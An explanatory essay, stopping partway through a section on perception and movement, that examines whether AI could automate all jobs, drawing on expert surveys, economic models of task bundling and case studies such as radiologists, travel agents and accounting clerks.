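# Could AI automate all jobs, and what would a society have to decide first?

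## What would it mean to automate all jobs?

Full automation is a state in which machines do all the work that people now get paid for. No economy has come near it. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers discuss it because artificial intelligence (AI) may come to handle work of every kind, including the writing and judging that earlier machines, such as looms and tractors, left to people. The phrase can mean either that machines *can* do all this work or that they *do* it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing capacity to run it. AGI would make full automation possible, but whether machines then did all the work would depend on costs, laws and what people want.

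### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A task is one type of work, a job is a paid position in which one person is responsible for a set of tasks, and an occupation is a category of similar jobs. Matt Robinson's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (Chicago Booth Review, November 2026) illustrates the difference with radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. A radiologist reads scans for abnormalities, checks them against the patient's history, decides how urgent they are, tells other clinicians what the scan shows, and signs the report. Each of these is a task, the post that one radiologist holds at one hospital is a job, and "radiologist" is the occupation.

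Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. The American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared, including tools that spot possible tumours and tools that flag urgent scans. These two kinds of tool help with two of the five tasks above, so a crude count that weights every task equally gives radiologists an exposure of at least 40 per cent. Exposure does not measure job losses. If AI sped up all five tasks a little, exposure would be 100 per cent and radiologists would still be doing every one of them. A hospital whose radiologists work faster could employ fewer of them or order more scans, and demand for radiologists has grown over the past decade.

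### Four separate questions

Automating all jobs raises four questions: whether machines can do the work, whether they are cheaper than people, whether law and custom allow it, and whether it would be good. Answering yes to one does not answer the others.

Researchers can test whether a machine can do a task. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of how well language models did more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what workers do. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models succeeded roughly 60 per cent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70 per cent of the time by the third quarter of 2025. The paper projects that, if the trend holds, models will succeed 88 to 97 per cent of the time on most text-based tasks by 2030, at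 a quality that is just good enough. The study included only tasks that a language model could at least attempt, so the results exclude manual work.

An AI system may match a good accountant but cost more to run than the accountant's salary, in which case firms have no reason to switch. Whether AI is allowed to do a job, and whether it should, are separate questions from capability and cost. Suppose an AI system reads every filing in a burglary trial and passes sentence, appeal courts overturn its sentences less often than those of human judges, and each case costs a few dollars. It still could not serve as a judge where the law requires judges to be human. A legislature could change the law, but people could still disagree about whether it should. One defendant may want the more consistent judge, while another may feel that only someone who could be tried for a crime herself should send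 people to prison, and error rates cannot settle which of them is right.

### Why people might still have jobs

In Chicago Booth Review, Robinson criticises forecasts of job loss for moving too quickly from what the technology can do to what happens in the labour market. This blurs the differences between three claims: that machines can do every task, that no task needs a person, and that nobody has a job.

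Even if machines can do every task, some tasks may still need a person. A jury's verdict needs people as long as the law requires human jurors, and much ordinary work needs them as long as there are too few machines to do it.

The claim that no task needs a person is stronger. It means that the economy could produce everything it produces without people, both legally and in practice. Even then people could have jobs, because employers hire for reasons other than need. Cafés still employ baristas, although vending machines have sold coffee for decades. A person may also be the better bargain for some work if the machines that could do it well are more valuable elsewhere, which is an argument from comparative advantage. Or a government may want people in work. The economist Bharat Chandar, in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, imagines a state that pays a million dollars a year to anyone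 who works 40 hours a week, and expects that a lot of people would do so. A job exists when somebody wants to hire and somebody else wants the work at that pay, and neither claim about machines determines whether they will.

Employment could also collapse while some tasks still needed people, if most people no longer cared to work. D'Orlando's *Technological Unemployment in the Era of AI* defines "full unemployment" as a situation in which either almost nobody is willing to work at the going wage or no firm is willing to hire at a wage above subsistence. Employment figures would look much the same in both cases, but people's lives would differ, because in the first they have turned work down and in the second they cannot find work that pays enough to live on.

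Chandar expects employment to fall in the long run because more people will be able to afford not to work. If AI makes the economy much richer, more of people's income may come from owning capital or from government payments. Such income lets people afford time off (economists call this an income effect). Unlike a higher wage, it doesn't also encourage them to work more by raising the pay for an extra hour (a substitution effect). Chandar's precedent is the European aristocracy of the 18th and 19th centuries, who lived on rents and left work to others. The argument holds only if the money reaches most households, and Chandar says explicitly that he makes no claim about inequality.

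Chandar's forecast also shows that a short question can be read in several ways. *The Wall Street Journal* asked a panel of 16 economists about AI's effect on jobs. Five predicted a net loss, eight no change and two a net gain. Chandar, one of the five, took the question to be about the share of prime-age adults in the labour force some 50 years from now. Another economist could as reasonably have considered hours or wages, or the next five years. "Net job loss" would also cover both of D'Orlando's situations, the comfortable one and the desperate one.

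### Predictions from Keynes to Musk

People worried that machines would take their work long before computers existed. In 1589 Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine, fearing that it would make beggars of her subjects. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes named the problem "technological unemployment" and asked how people would live with so much leisure. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel prize, forecast that by 1985 machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". More recently, Chicago Booth Review reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years. Elon Musk has said that if AI turns out well, "probably none of us will have a job" and work will be optional.

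These men did not all predict the same thing. Simon's forecast was about what machines would be able to do, and it could have come true without anyone losing a job. Musk predicts the end of employment and presents it as good news. Amodei's forecast is about the next few years and falls far short of full automation, since with unemployment at 20 per cent, four out of five people in the labour force would still have work.

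Simon's failed prediction is a good reason to distrust confident dates for full automation, but it is weaker evidence that full automation cannot happen. Most economists have held that new technology puts people out of work only temporarily, until lower prices, adjusting wages and new demand bring them back. D'Orlando points out that this theory assumes machines can never replace people in everything. That has been true of every machine so far, but whether it is true of AI is in dispute. He argues that we cannot rule out full unemployment based on the past, but he does not predict it.

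### How the wording changes the forecast

Katja Grace's research project, AI Impacts, has surveyed AI researchers on these matters since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) documents the October 2023 round, for which the team wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before and offered them $50 each. The team had 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 per cent.

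In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked about full automation in two ways. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to accomplish every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and 1,714 answered. They asked others when machines could be built that would do the same for every *occupation*, and 774 answered. They told both groups to ignore any intrinsic advantage of being human, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". The questions therefore cover ability and cost, but not law, custom or desirability.

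The forecast reached a 50 per cent chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. The team fitted a curve to the three pairs of a year and a probability that each respondent gave, and took the dates from the average of all the curves, so neither date is a typical researcher's answer. But the raw answers are also far apart. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found that when the team asked for the chance within 20 years, the median answer was 30 per cent for tasks and 2 per cent for occupations.

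The date for occupations should come no later than the date for tasks, because if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. Yet it came 69 years later. The two questions went to different people, so no respondent contradicted himself, but the gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds, so an unlucky sample does not explain it. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know the cause, though they mention some differences between the questions. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate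 may well name a later year. Respondents may also have seen an occupation as more than the sum of its tasks, which would be a sensible view.

Because of the instruction about feasibility, the estimate for occupations requires only capability, not economic deployment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) misreads the question as requiring both, and some of the respondents may have done the same.

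Smaller changes of wording also changed the dates. On the tasks question, people asked for the year for a given probability put the 50 per cent point 17 years away, while people asked for the probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Adamczewski, who thinks the answers about tasks and occupations belong together, pooled them and got a 20 per cent chance by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103. He took the median of the curves where the original team took the mean, a choice he has little confidence in. A single date also doesn't show how much the researchers disagreed. For 2048, a quarter of them gave a chance below 1 per cent and another quarter gave one above 60 per cent. Adamczewski also found that other writers report the tasks result far more often than the occupations result, so a reader who has seen only one of the two dates has probably seen 2047, the date for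 tasks.

In April and May 2026, a more recent survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), asked a panel of experts about "AGI" in a narrower sense than the one above. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, which leaves out work such as plumbing and surgery. It may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour, so "AGI" could arrive by this standard while hiring a person was still cheaper. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists, and a median year of 2050 if that happens.

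The dates from the 2023 survey are best treated as out of date. The forecast for occupations was 2136 in the 2016 survey, 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey, and a forecast that can move by 48 years between consecutive surveys is not very reliable. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a newer round, which Todd (2026) dates to December 2024 in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd notes that the median estimate in that round was that AI would not solve an open mathematical problem of the rank of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set with a million-dollar prize for each, until about 2054. He writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Mathematics requires no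 physical work or licence to practise, so this apparent 28-year error is a poor guide to how far out 2116 might be, but it is a good reason not to plan around the 2023 dates.

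## Why does automating tasks not eliminate the occupation?

Machines can take over most of a job's tasks without eliminating the job, because the employer still needs someone to do the rest. How much this protects workers depends on how many tasks the job has, how hard they are to separate, and whether customers buy more when the work gets cheaper.

### How many jobs lose every task

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) models each job as a set of core tasks and assumes that the job needs a person until machines have taken over all of them. If machines have taken over a share b of all tasks in the economy, and losing one task does not change a job's chance of losing another, then a job with n core tasks has lost all of them with probability b to the power n, just as the chance of n heads in a row is one half to the power n.

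If machines do 90 per cent of all tasks, a job with ten core tasks has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, of no longer needing a person. If they do 99 per cent, the probability is 0.99¹⁰, or 90 per cent. The same sum for other jobs gives these shares of jobs that need nobody:

| Core tasks in the job | Machines do 50% of tasks | Machines do 90% | Machines do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
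| 3 | 13% | 73% | 97% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | almost none | 12% | 82% |

Jobs with many tasks disappear late in automation, and then quickly. Automating the first 90 per cent of tasks removes the need for a person in about a third of ten-task jobs, and automating the next 9 per cent removes it in another half or more of ten-task jobs. The number of jobs would therefore change little for a long time even if machines were taking over tasks at a steady pace, so low job losses early on are weak evidence about later losses.

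Pay in the surviving jobs does not have to fall as the number of jobs falls. Near full automation in Edhan and Hellman's model, the shrinking share of human tasks reduces total labour income and the number of jobs at the same rate, so it does not by itself change the average income per surviving job. That average can hold steady or even rise if AI and capital make the remaining workers more productive. But it covers only the jobs that are left. If total labour income goes to zero while as many people as before offer their labour, the return to each unit of labour offered also goes to zero.

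The estimate of how many jobs are fully automated depends heavily on the assumption that tasks are automated independently of one another. If every job had ten tasks that were always automated together, automating 90 per cent of all tasks would fully automate 90 per cent of jobs. If every job instead kept exactly one task, no job would be fully automated. A copywriter's tasks mostly require the same skill with text, so an AI that can do one can probably do the others, while nearly all of a roofer's tasks require being physically on a roof. Such clustering leaves more jobs fully automated and more untouched than independence would. Legal responsibility has the opposite effect, because it spreads tasks that only a person may do, such as signing an audit, across many jobs.

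The formula also leaves out firms' incentives. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas imagines a task that costs $10 million to automate. The firm would still have to pay the worker if she had 19 other tasks that machines cannot do, but it would save her whole wage if this were her last one. Firms therefore have the strongest incentive to automate jobs with few tasks, and Imas worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who score higher on most measures of exposure. A reader commenting on the essay points out that a consultant's job could also become one with few tasks once other firms have worked out how to automate most of it, in which case the consultant would become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value.

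Jobs that consist mainly of one kind of task seem to be rare. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, sorted about 19,000 detailed tasks into 38 kinds and had a language model estimate how each occupation divides its time among them. One kind of task takes up more than half the time in only 2 per cent of occupations. This figure counts occupations rather than workers, and a single occupation can employ many people, as truck driving does with about 3 million Americans.

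### Weak and strong bundles

Even when a machine can do a task well, separating that task from the rest of the job may cause problems. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, model a job with two tasks, one of which AI can help with. The AI can either assist a person who does both tasks or do its task alone while the person does the other. The tasks form a weak bundle if splitting them is cheap and a strong bundle if it is costly.

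Some invented figures show when a firm would split a job between a worker and an AI. A tax adviser who costs $60 an hour spends an hour preparing a client's return and an hour advising the client, so each client costs the firm $120. With an AI assistant she prepares the return in half the time, and the cost falls to $90. An AI that prepares the return by itself costs $5, which brings the total to $65 plus any cost of splitting the job, such as the time she needs to understand a return she didn't prepare. The firm gains from the split if that cost is below $25, or 25 minutes of her time. If she can learn what she needs from a ten-minute summary, the firm will split the job, and she will only give advice. If she has to study the return for 40 minutes before she can advise on it, the firm will leave both tasks with her and use the AI as an assistant.

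According to a trade report on longform.social, splitting up a job's tasks is costly in the paper when one person must take liability for all of them, when doing one task improves performance at another, or when the tasks need a shared context. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, gives examples in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*. A radiologist who has spoken with the patient and read the clinical record reads the scan better than one who sees only the image. If a person signs a document drafted by an AI and it turns out to be wrong, banks and regulators will want to know who is responsible, but it may be impossible to tell whether the person or the AI caused the error.

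Garicano adds that firms often cannot tell in advance which task a customer will need. His co-author Yanhui Wu spent time at a customer service company in Hangzhou that had used its own AI model for two years. A call that starts as a routine query can turn into a delicate complaint. The company still needed human agents to notice what a customer was not saying outright. A senior manager there told Wu that separating out the routine work would require too much switching between the AI and human agents.

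In a weak bundle, the AI takes over its task and the person's job gets narrower. In the model, workers lose from this when customers buy only a little more as the price falls. In a strong bundle, the person still sells the whole service and keeps a larger share of the revenue. But strong bundles do not protect the number of jobs. The tax adviser who keeps both tasks now spends an hour and a half on each client instead of two hours, so her firm needs a quarter fewer adviser hours to serve the same clients.

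Garicano's main example of a weak bundle is the travel agent. Searching for flights and issuing tickets was easy to separate from the rest of the work, and employment of travel agents in the United States is now more than 60 per cent below its peak during the dot-com boom. The agents who stayed moved to planning expensive trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025. His example of a strong bundle is the accountant. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated a 94 per cent probability of automation for accountants and auditors. The United States now has 1.6 million of them, and official projections show the occupation growing by 5 per cent through 2034. The same projections show a 6 per cent decline for bookkeeping and accounting clerks, whose bundle Garicano considers weak.

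These examples fit the theory, but Garicano picked them after the results were known. Measuring the cost of splitting a bundle in advance is much harder than calling the bundle strong once the occupation has survived. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a summary of a talk he gave in July, says that good research on which bundles will survive is lacking.

Splitting a job can also become easier. In that talk Garicano described unbundling, rather than automation, as the real threat to workers. If it becomes easy to coordinate people and machines, AI can take more tasks out of a job until many more people can do what remains, which therefore pays less. For example, the AI that prepares tax returns might also learn to brief the adviser in two minutes, and a legislature might let the AI's maker take on the liability. The bundle would then be weak, even though the AI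 had become no better at preparing returns.

### O-ring production

A person who stays in the job may also become more valuable. In 1986 a faulty rubber seal, called an O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although many other parts worked. The economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the seal in 1993. In this theory, a product's value depends on every step going well, because the qualities of the steps multiply. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks.

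Suppose a worker has eight hours and four tasks, and each hour spent on a task adds one unit of quality to it. Output is the product of the four qualities, so if she spends two hours on each task, it is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If a machine takes over one task and does it as well as she did, at quality 2, she can spend two hours and 40 minutes on each of the others, and output rises to about 38. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. If a second task is automated at the same quality, she can spend four hours on each of the remaining two, and output rises to 64.

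Automating tasks can also raise output when the machines do them worse than the worker did. If machines take over k of n tasks, output rises as long as their quality is greater than the worker's original quality multiplied by ((n − k)/n) to the power (n − k)/k. For one task out of four, this multiplier is 0.75³, so output rises if the machine is more than about 42 per cent as good as the worker was.

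Automating a third task at quality 2 leaves output at 64. She now spends all eight hours on the last task and does it at quality 8. If the firm automates that one too, output falls back to 16, its level before any automation, because a machine that matches her original quality is now only a quarter as good as she is at that task. Gans and Goldfarb therefore argue that labour income can rise under partial automation, and that exposure measures that simply add up tasks overstate displacement when the tasks depend on each other.

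The gains from the four steps in this example are 22, 26, zero and minus 48, so the value of automating one task depends on which others the firm has already automated. Firms may therefore wait a long time and then adopt several tools at once, even if the technology improves smoothly.

How much the last task gains depends on the assumption, generous to the worker, that quality keeps growing in proportion to time. A lawyer who spends a whole day on a question that used to get an hour will probably give a better answer, but hardly one eight times as good. Where extra attention soon stops helping, the last task gains less, and a machine can take it over at a lower level of quality. Gans also warns in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that wages become harder to predict when full automation is credible, because the worker's contribution may be worth more but the firm has a better alternative to her.

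### Chains of adjacent steps

Both of these models give people some protection from automation, but in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), dependence between tasks can speed automation up. The paper treats work as a sequence of steps. A data scientist, for example, defines a business question, finds the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. An AI can do the middle three steps, passing each result straight to the next step, and the data scientist checks only the report. The paper calls such a run of steps a chain.

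A chain of AI steps needs only one check, however long it is. Suppose the data scientist takes 20 minutes to check the report, and the AI gets the analysis and the report right in 80 per cent of attempts. If she has it try again after each failure, she spends an average of 25 minutes checking. She could find the data herself in 15 minutes, while checking data the AI found would take her 20, so she would do this step by hand if it stood alone. But if she adds it to the chain and the AI finds the right data 90 per cent of the time, the whole chain succeeds in 72 per cent of attempts and her average checking time rises to about 28 minutes. Adding the step therefore takes her about three more minutes of checking but saves her the 15 minutes of finding the data.

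AI may take over a step that a person does better, because AI already does the steps next to it. The usual economic rule, that each step goes to whoever has the comparative advantage in it, can therefore fail. Improvements in AI can also have little effect for years and then a large one, when AI becomes reliable enough to make a longer chain of automated steps profitable. A firm may then reorganise the whole process and hire one person, possibly with less skill, to oversee the AI in place of several skilled people who each did a step.

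The order of tasks also affects how much of a job AI can automate, so two jobs with the same exposure to AI could be automated to very different degrees. A lecturer does her background research, slides and examples before the lecture, so an AI can do them all in sequence. A tutor does similar tasks between questions to the student, so an AI would have to hand the work back every few minutes.

Demirer and colleagues tested this theory by combining ratings of which tasks AI could speed up with Anthropic's data on what people use its AI for. They found that the steps done by AI tend to be next to each other, and that AI does fewer of the steps it could speed up in occupations where those steps are scattered. When similar steps occur in different occupations, AI is more likely to do them where it also does the neighbouring steps. These results agree with the theory. However, a language model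 supplied the order of steps in each occupation, so the test depends on how closely that order matches the way people work.

Chaining is also one reason to doubt that tasks are automated independently. If AI tends to automate neighbouring tasks together, more jobs will lose all their tasks at a given level of automation than the formula predicts, because it assumes independence.

### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

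What happens to the people in an occupation also depends on *which* tasks go. Computers took over much of the routine work of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks after 1980, and most economic theories would predict similar results for the two. Autor and Thompson's *Expertise*, which appeared in the Journal of the European Economic Association in 2025, found opposite ones:

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
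|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, number | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Accounting clerks, real hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks, number | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks, real hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Accounting software took over the less demanding parts of the accounting clerk's job, such as filing and simple arithmetic. The remaining work was mostly solving problems, such as reconciling accounts that did not match. Fewer people could do this, and those who could were better paid. For inventory clerks, the hard part had been tracking stock and calculating prices. Scanners and software took that over and left counting and shelving, which almost anyone can do, so more people entered the occupation and pay fell.

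The explanation depends on each job being a bundle of tasks. Autor and Thompson assume that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all of its remaining tasks, and that anyone who can do a harder task can also do an easier one. Automating the hardest task therefore lets in people who could not do it, while automating easy tasks raises the average difficulty of the rest. The same task can be hard in one occupation and easy in another. Software that proofreads helps a professor, for whom proofreading is a chore, but may lower the pay of an editorial assistant, for whom it is a skill.

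*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) measures the expertise required in 303 occupations from the words in official task descriptions, rather than by judging each task individually. It assumes that rare words tied to one field, such as engineering or masonry, indicate specialised knowledge. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18 per cent and employment tended to fall. The number of tasks had a separate effect, with occupations growing when they gained tasks and shrinking when they lost them.

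They acknowledge a second possible reason for the decline in the number of accounting clerks. Computers let each clerk do more, and firms may not have wanted more bookkeeping done. Both causes could have contributed. Pay and employment clearly moved in opposite directions, but the reason is less clear.

Automation can lower the skill and pay of an occupation and later raise them. Amazon's inventory systems first took the thinking out of warehouse work, which became plentiful and low-paid. The company now plans to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots, and the remaining jobs could be fewer, more technical and better paid. Harford (2025), in *Whose job is safe from AI?*, adds that automation also changes the quality of the work. Spreadsheets freed accountants from sums and left them the interesting problems, while headsets that direct warehouse workers to the next shelf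 removed the last thing they had to think about.

People in the same occupation can also fare differently. Freund and Mann used pay and job histories from a long-running American survey to estimate how good individual workers are at different tasks, then simulated automation by language models. In the simulation, office workers who had chosen their jobs because they were good at processing information moved to other occupations and took large pay cuts. Their colleagues who were better with customers stayed and gained. The largest gains went to people who entered these occupations for the first time, because the tasks that had kept them out were now automated. This is a projection, but it shows how an occupation's average pay could rise while many of its original workers earn less.

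### Radiologists since 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, said that people should stop training radiologists. According to Faster, Please's *AI and the radiologist apocalypse that wasn't*, which draws on a New York Times report, he predicted that radiologists would be obsolete within five years.

Radiology was a reasonable occupation to choose because the images are digital, the task looks like recognising patterns, and the answers are easy to score. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes models that detect hundreds of diseases faster and more accurately than radiologists in benchmark tests, and a few products that regulators allow to work without a doctor looking at the image. Radiology accounts for roughly three-quarters of all medical AI devices.

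Radiologists did not become obsolete. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55 per cent more of them when the New York Times report appeared than in 2016. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, puts their average salary at $571,000 in 2025. In November 2026, Siddiqui's *Addressing Radiology’s Workforce Crisis* still described a shortage of radiologists and growing numbers of scans. The San Francisco Bay Area is also short of 600 imaging technicians, who operate the scanners, according to Patrick O'Donnell and Mike Jones (2026) in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*.

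Several of the mechanisms above probably contributed. A model that reads images does not talk to patients, advise surgeons or decide hard cases. Demand also grew. Inside Story, an Australian magazine, cites the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images and each radiologist could do more work. When scanning gets faster and cheaper, doctors order more scans, and the added work can outweigh the time saved on each one.

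The record refutes Hinton's date and the inference that a hospital doesn't need radiologists if AI can read scans. We can't tell from it how many radiologists there would have been without AI. If the number of scans had stayed at its 2016 level, the same tools might have led to job cuts, which is roughly what happened to travel agents. Radiology is also famous because the prediction about it failed, so it is a poor sample of occupations in general. An economist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez considers most jobs reasonably safe only as long as AI does not make a leap to something like AGI. Radiologists have not yet had to compete with an AI that could also talk to the patient and advise the surgeon.

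### How an occupation can survive and still shrink

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, who had earlier warned of mass white-collar unemployment, was more hopeful, saying that if AI does 90 per cent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 per cent. Gans points out that if workers spend a tenth as long on each unit of work, each can produce ten times as much, so they will all keep their jobs only if customers buy ten times as much.

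Suppose automation lets each worker produce ten times as much, and the price falls to a tenth. Employment then depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If the elasticity is 1 and stays the same as the price falls, customers buy exactly ten times as much and employment does not change. At a constant 0.5, they buy about 3.2 times as much, and roughly two-thirds of the workers are no longer needed. At a constant 1.5, they buy about 32 times as much, and the occupation roughly triples in size. Imas gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each learns to make ten a day and customers want no more calculators than before, nine workers lose their jobs, but the occupation of calculator maker still exists.

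Firms can also change what the jobs are. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans 2026) models a job's pay as depending on its most expert task. Having an expert do simple tasks therefore wastes expensive time, but splitting the work means the next person must reconstruct what the last one did. Firms balance these two costs when they set the boundaries between jobs, and AI changes both. A machine that connects easily to other systems can split a job in two. AI that only makes it easier to pick up where somebody else left off can lead a firm to redraw its jobs without automating any task. A hospital that uses AI to read images might have its radiologists handle consultations and supervise the AI, or it might give the supervision to a separate specialist.

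Gans also finds that a strong bundle can protect the most expert job while the less expert job that included the automated task disappears, a less comforting result for people starting their careers. Firms would still employ senior lawyers, for instance, but not the juniors who reviewed documents for them.

In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), Jason Furman estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the White House Council of Economic Advisers did when he chaired it under President Obama from 2013 to 2017. The council, which advises the president, has a staff of about 35, including roughly ten senior economists and ten junior staff. Reducing it to ten people would cut the staff by about 70 per cent, but the council would still exist, have a chair and employ economists.

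As a junior staff member under President Clinton, Furman tracked data, wrote short memos and helped with speeches. He believes AI directed by senior people could do 95 per cent of that work. The other 5 per cent included finding Joseph Stiglitz a new tie after he spilled something on his. As chair, Furman briefed the president, testified to Congress and sat in meetings, which he thinks AI cannot do. Much of the work of junior staff at the National Economic Council, a neighbouring White House office, is running meetings and building coalitions, so they may be safer than senior economists at his own office, and he doesn't attribute the difference to talent or rank.

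This is one experienced person's judgement, and nobody has tried to run the council with ten people. Many of Furman's friends and former colleagues disagreed with him. He also separates whether a smaller staff could reproduce the council's past work from what the council should do in future, and 35 people with AI might do a good deal more than 35 people did without it. As in the calculator problem, that would save their jobs only if the White House wanted more economic advice.

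A smaller staff would also affect who can do the senior jobs later. Furman says he would not be who he is without the training he got from Stiglitz and Janet Yellen as a junior economist. If AI does the junior work, a future chair will have to learn the job some other way.

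## Is there any work that machines could not do?

Furman thinks AI cannot brief a president or testify to Congress. He may well be right about current systems, but full automation is impossible only if there is some work that no machine could ever do. A short argument suggests that there is no such work.

### The argument that no work is beyond machines

The argument has three premises:

1. A person at work is a physical system, which takes in information through the senses and produces movements, including those of speaking and typing.
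2. Whatever a physical system does, some machine could reproduce as accurately as the job requires.
3. Machines can have senses and bodies of their own.

If all three are true, machines could do any task that we can describe by its result, such as rewiring a house or translating a contract.

The argument that machines could do any work people do can hold even if people are not purely physical. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, about 52 per cent accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind, and about 32 per cent favoured a non-physical view. An electrician's experience of blue may be something over and above the workings of her brain, as the philosopher David Chalmers would hold. But if signals running from her eye to her hand explain why she picks the blue wire, a machine with equivalent signals would pick it too. To reject the argument's premise, someone has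 to believe, as Descartes did, that a non-physical mind moves the body in ways that physics cannot account for. Neuroscientists have found no sign of this.

The premise about reproduction rests on the physicist David Deutsch's 1985 principle that a universal computer could simulate any finite physical system. It fits the known laws of physics, but nobody has proved it. Roger Penrose, a mathematician and physicist, argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that human understanding of mathematics depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate. Few specialists agreed. Even if Penrose is right, engineers could in principle build a machine that uses those processes, so his argument would limit computers rather than machines in general.

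A machine doesn't have to copy a person exactly to do their job. Brains may be so sensitive to small disturbances that nothing could ever predict each sentence a particular accountant will say. But her employer could replace her with another accountant who says different things and still get the accounts done.

A simulated calculation gives a real answer, but manual work such as plumbing requires a physical body, which is why the argument includes the premise about bodies. Human plumbers work with muscles, skin and a brain that runs on about 20 watts, and no known law of physics prevents a machine from having equally capable parts.

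The argument shows that machines could do all work, but not when they might do it or how much they would cost. In 1980 physicists in California turned a tiny amount of bismuth into gold, and gold mining carried on as before because their method cost vastly more than the gold was worth. Machines for some kinds of work might likewise remain too expensive to use, depending partly on the cost of compute. The argument also doesn't show that language models, or anything developers build from them, will ever do all work, so an objection can be right about present-day AI without refuting it.

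### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we know more than we can tell. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but hardly anyone can explain how. This was a serious obstacle to automation as long as programmers had to write down every rule a computer followed, because they could not write down a rule that nobody could state. In 2014 David Autor called the problem "Polanyi's paradox" and used it to explain why computers had taken over so much routine clerical work but little of the work that requires judgement, persuasion or manual skill.

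Machine learning weakened the obstacle by letting engineers supply examples instead of rules. To build a program that recognises birds, they collect photographs and label each by species. The program starts with random settings and guesses the species in each photograph. A procedure measures each error and adjusts the settings slightly to make the same mistake less likely. After enough rounds, the program can name birds in new photographs, although nobody told it how a wren differs from a sparrow. The engineers usually cannot state the rule it uses either. Language models learned tone and grammar in much the same way, by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text.

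Learning of this kind still needs examples, or at least some signal of success. A physiotherapist's sense of how hard to press leaves almost no record that a machine could learn from. In another common method, reinforcement learning, a system tries many solutions and learns from a score that shows which ones worked. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, credits this method with the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is hard to define or slow to appear, such as when choosing a new research direction.

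Firms can fill some of these gaps in the training material. A clinic, for example, could put pressure sensors in its physiotherapists' gloves. Polanyi's paradox is therefore a reasonable guide to which work machines will learn late, but it no longer gives much reason to think they can never learn it.

### Perception and movement

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that computers could play draughts or pass intelligence tests at an adult level long before they could see and move as well as a one-year-old. He explained that animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve sight, grasp and balance, so these very complicated abilities feel effortless, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. A second explanation, which fits current AI better, is that the internet holds a huge amount of writing to learn from but very little data on physical skills, such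 as how firmly to grip a wet glass.

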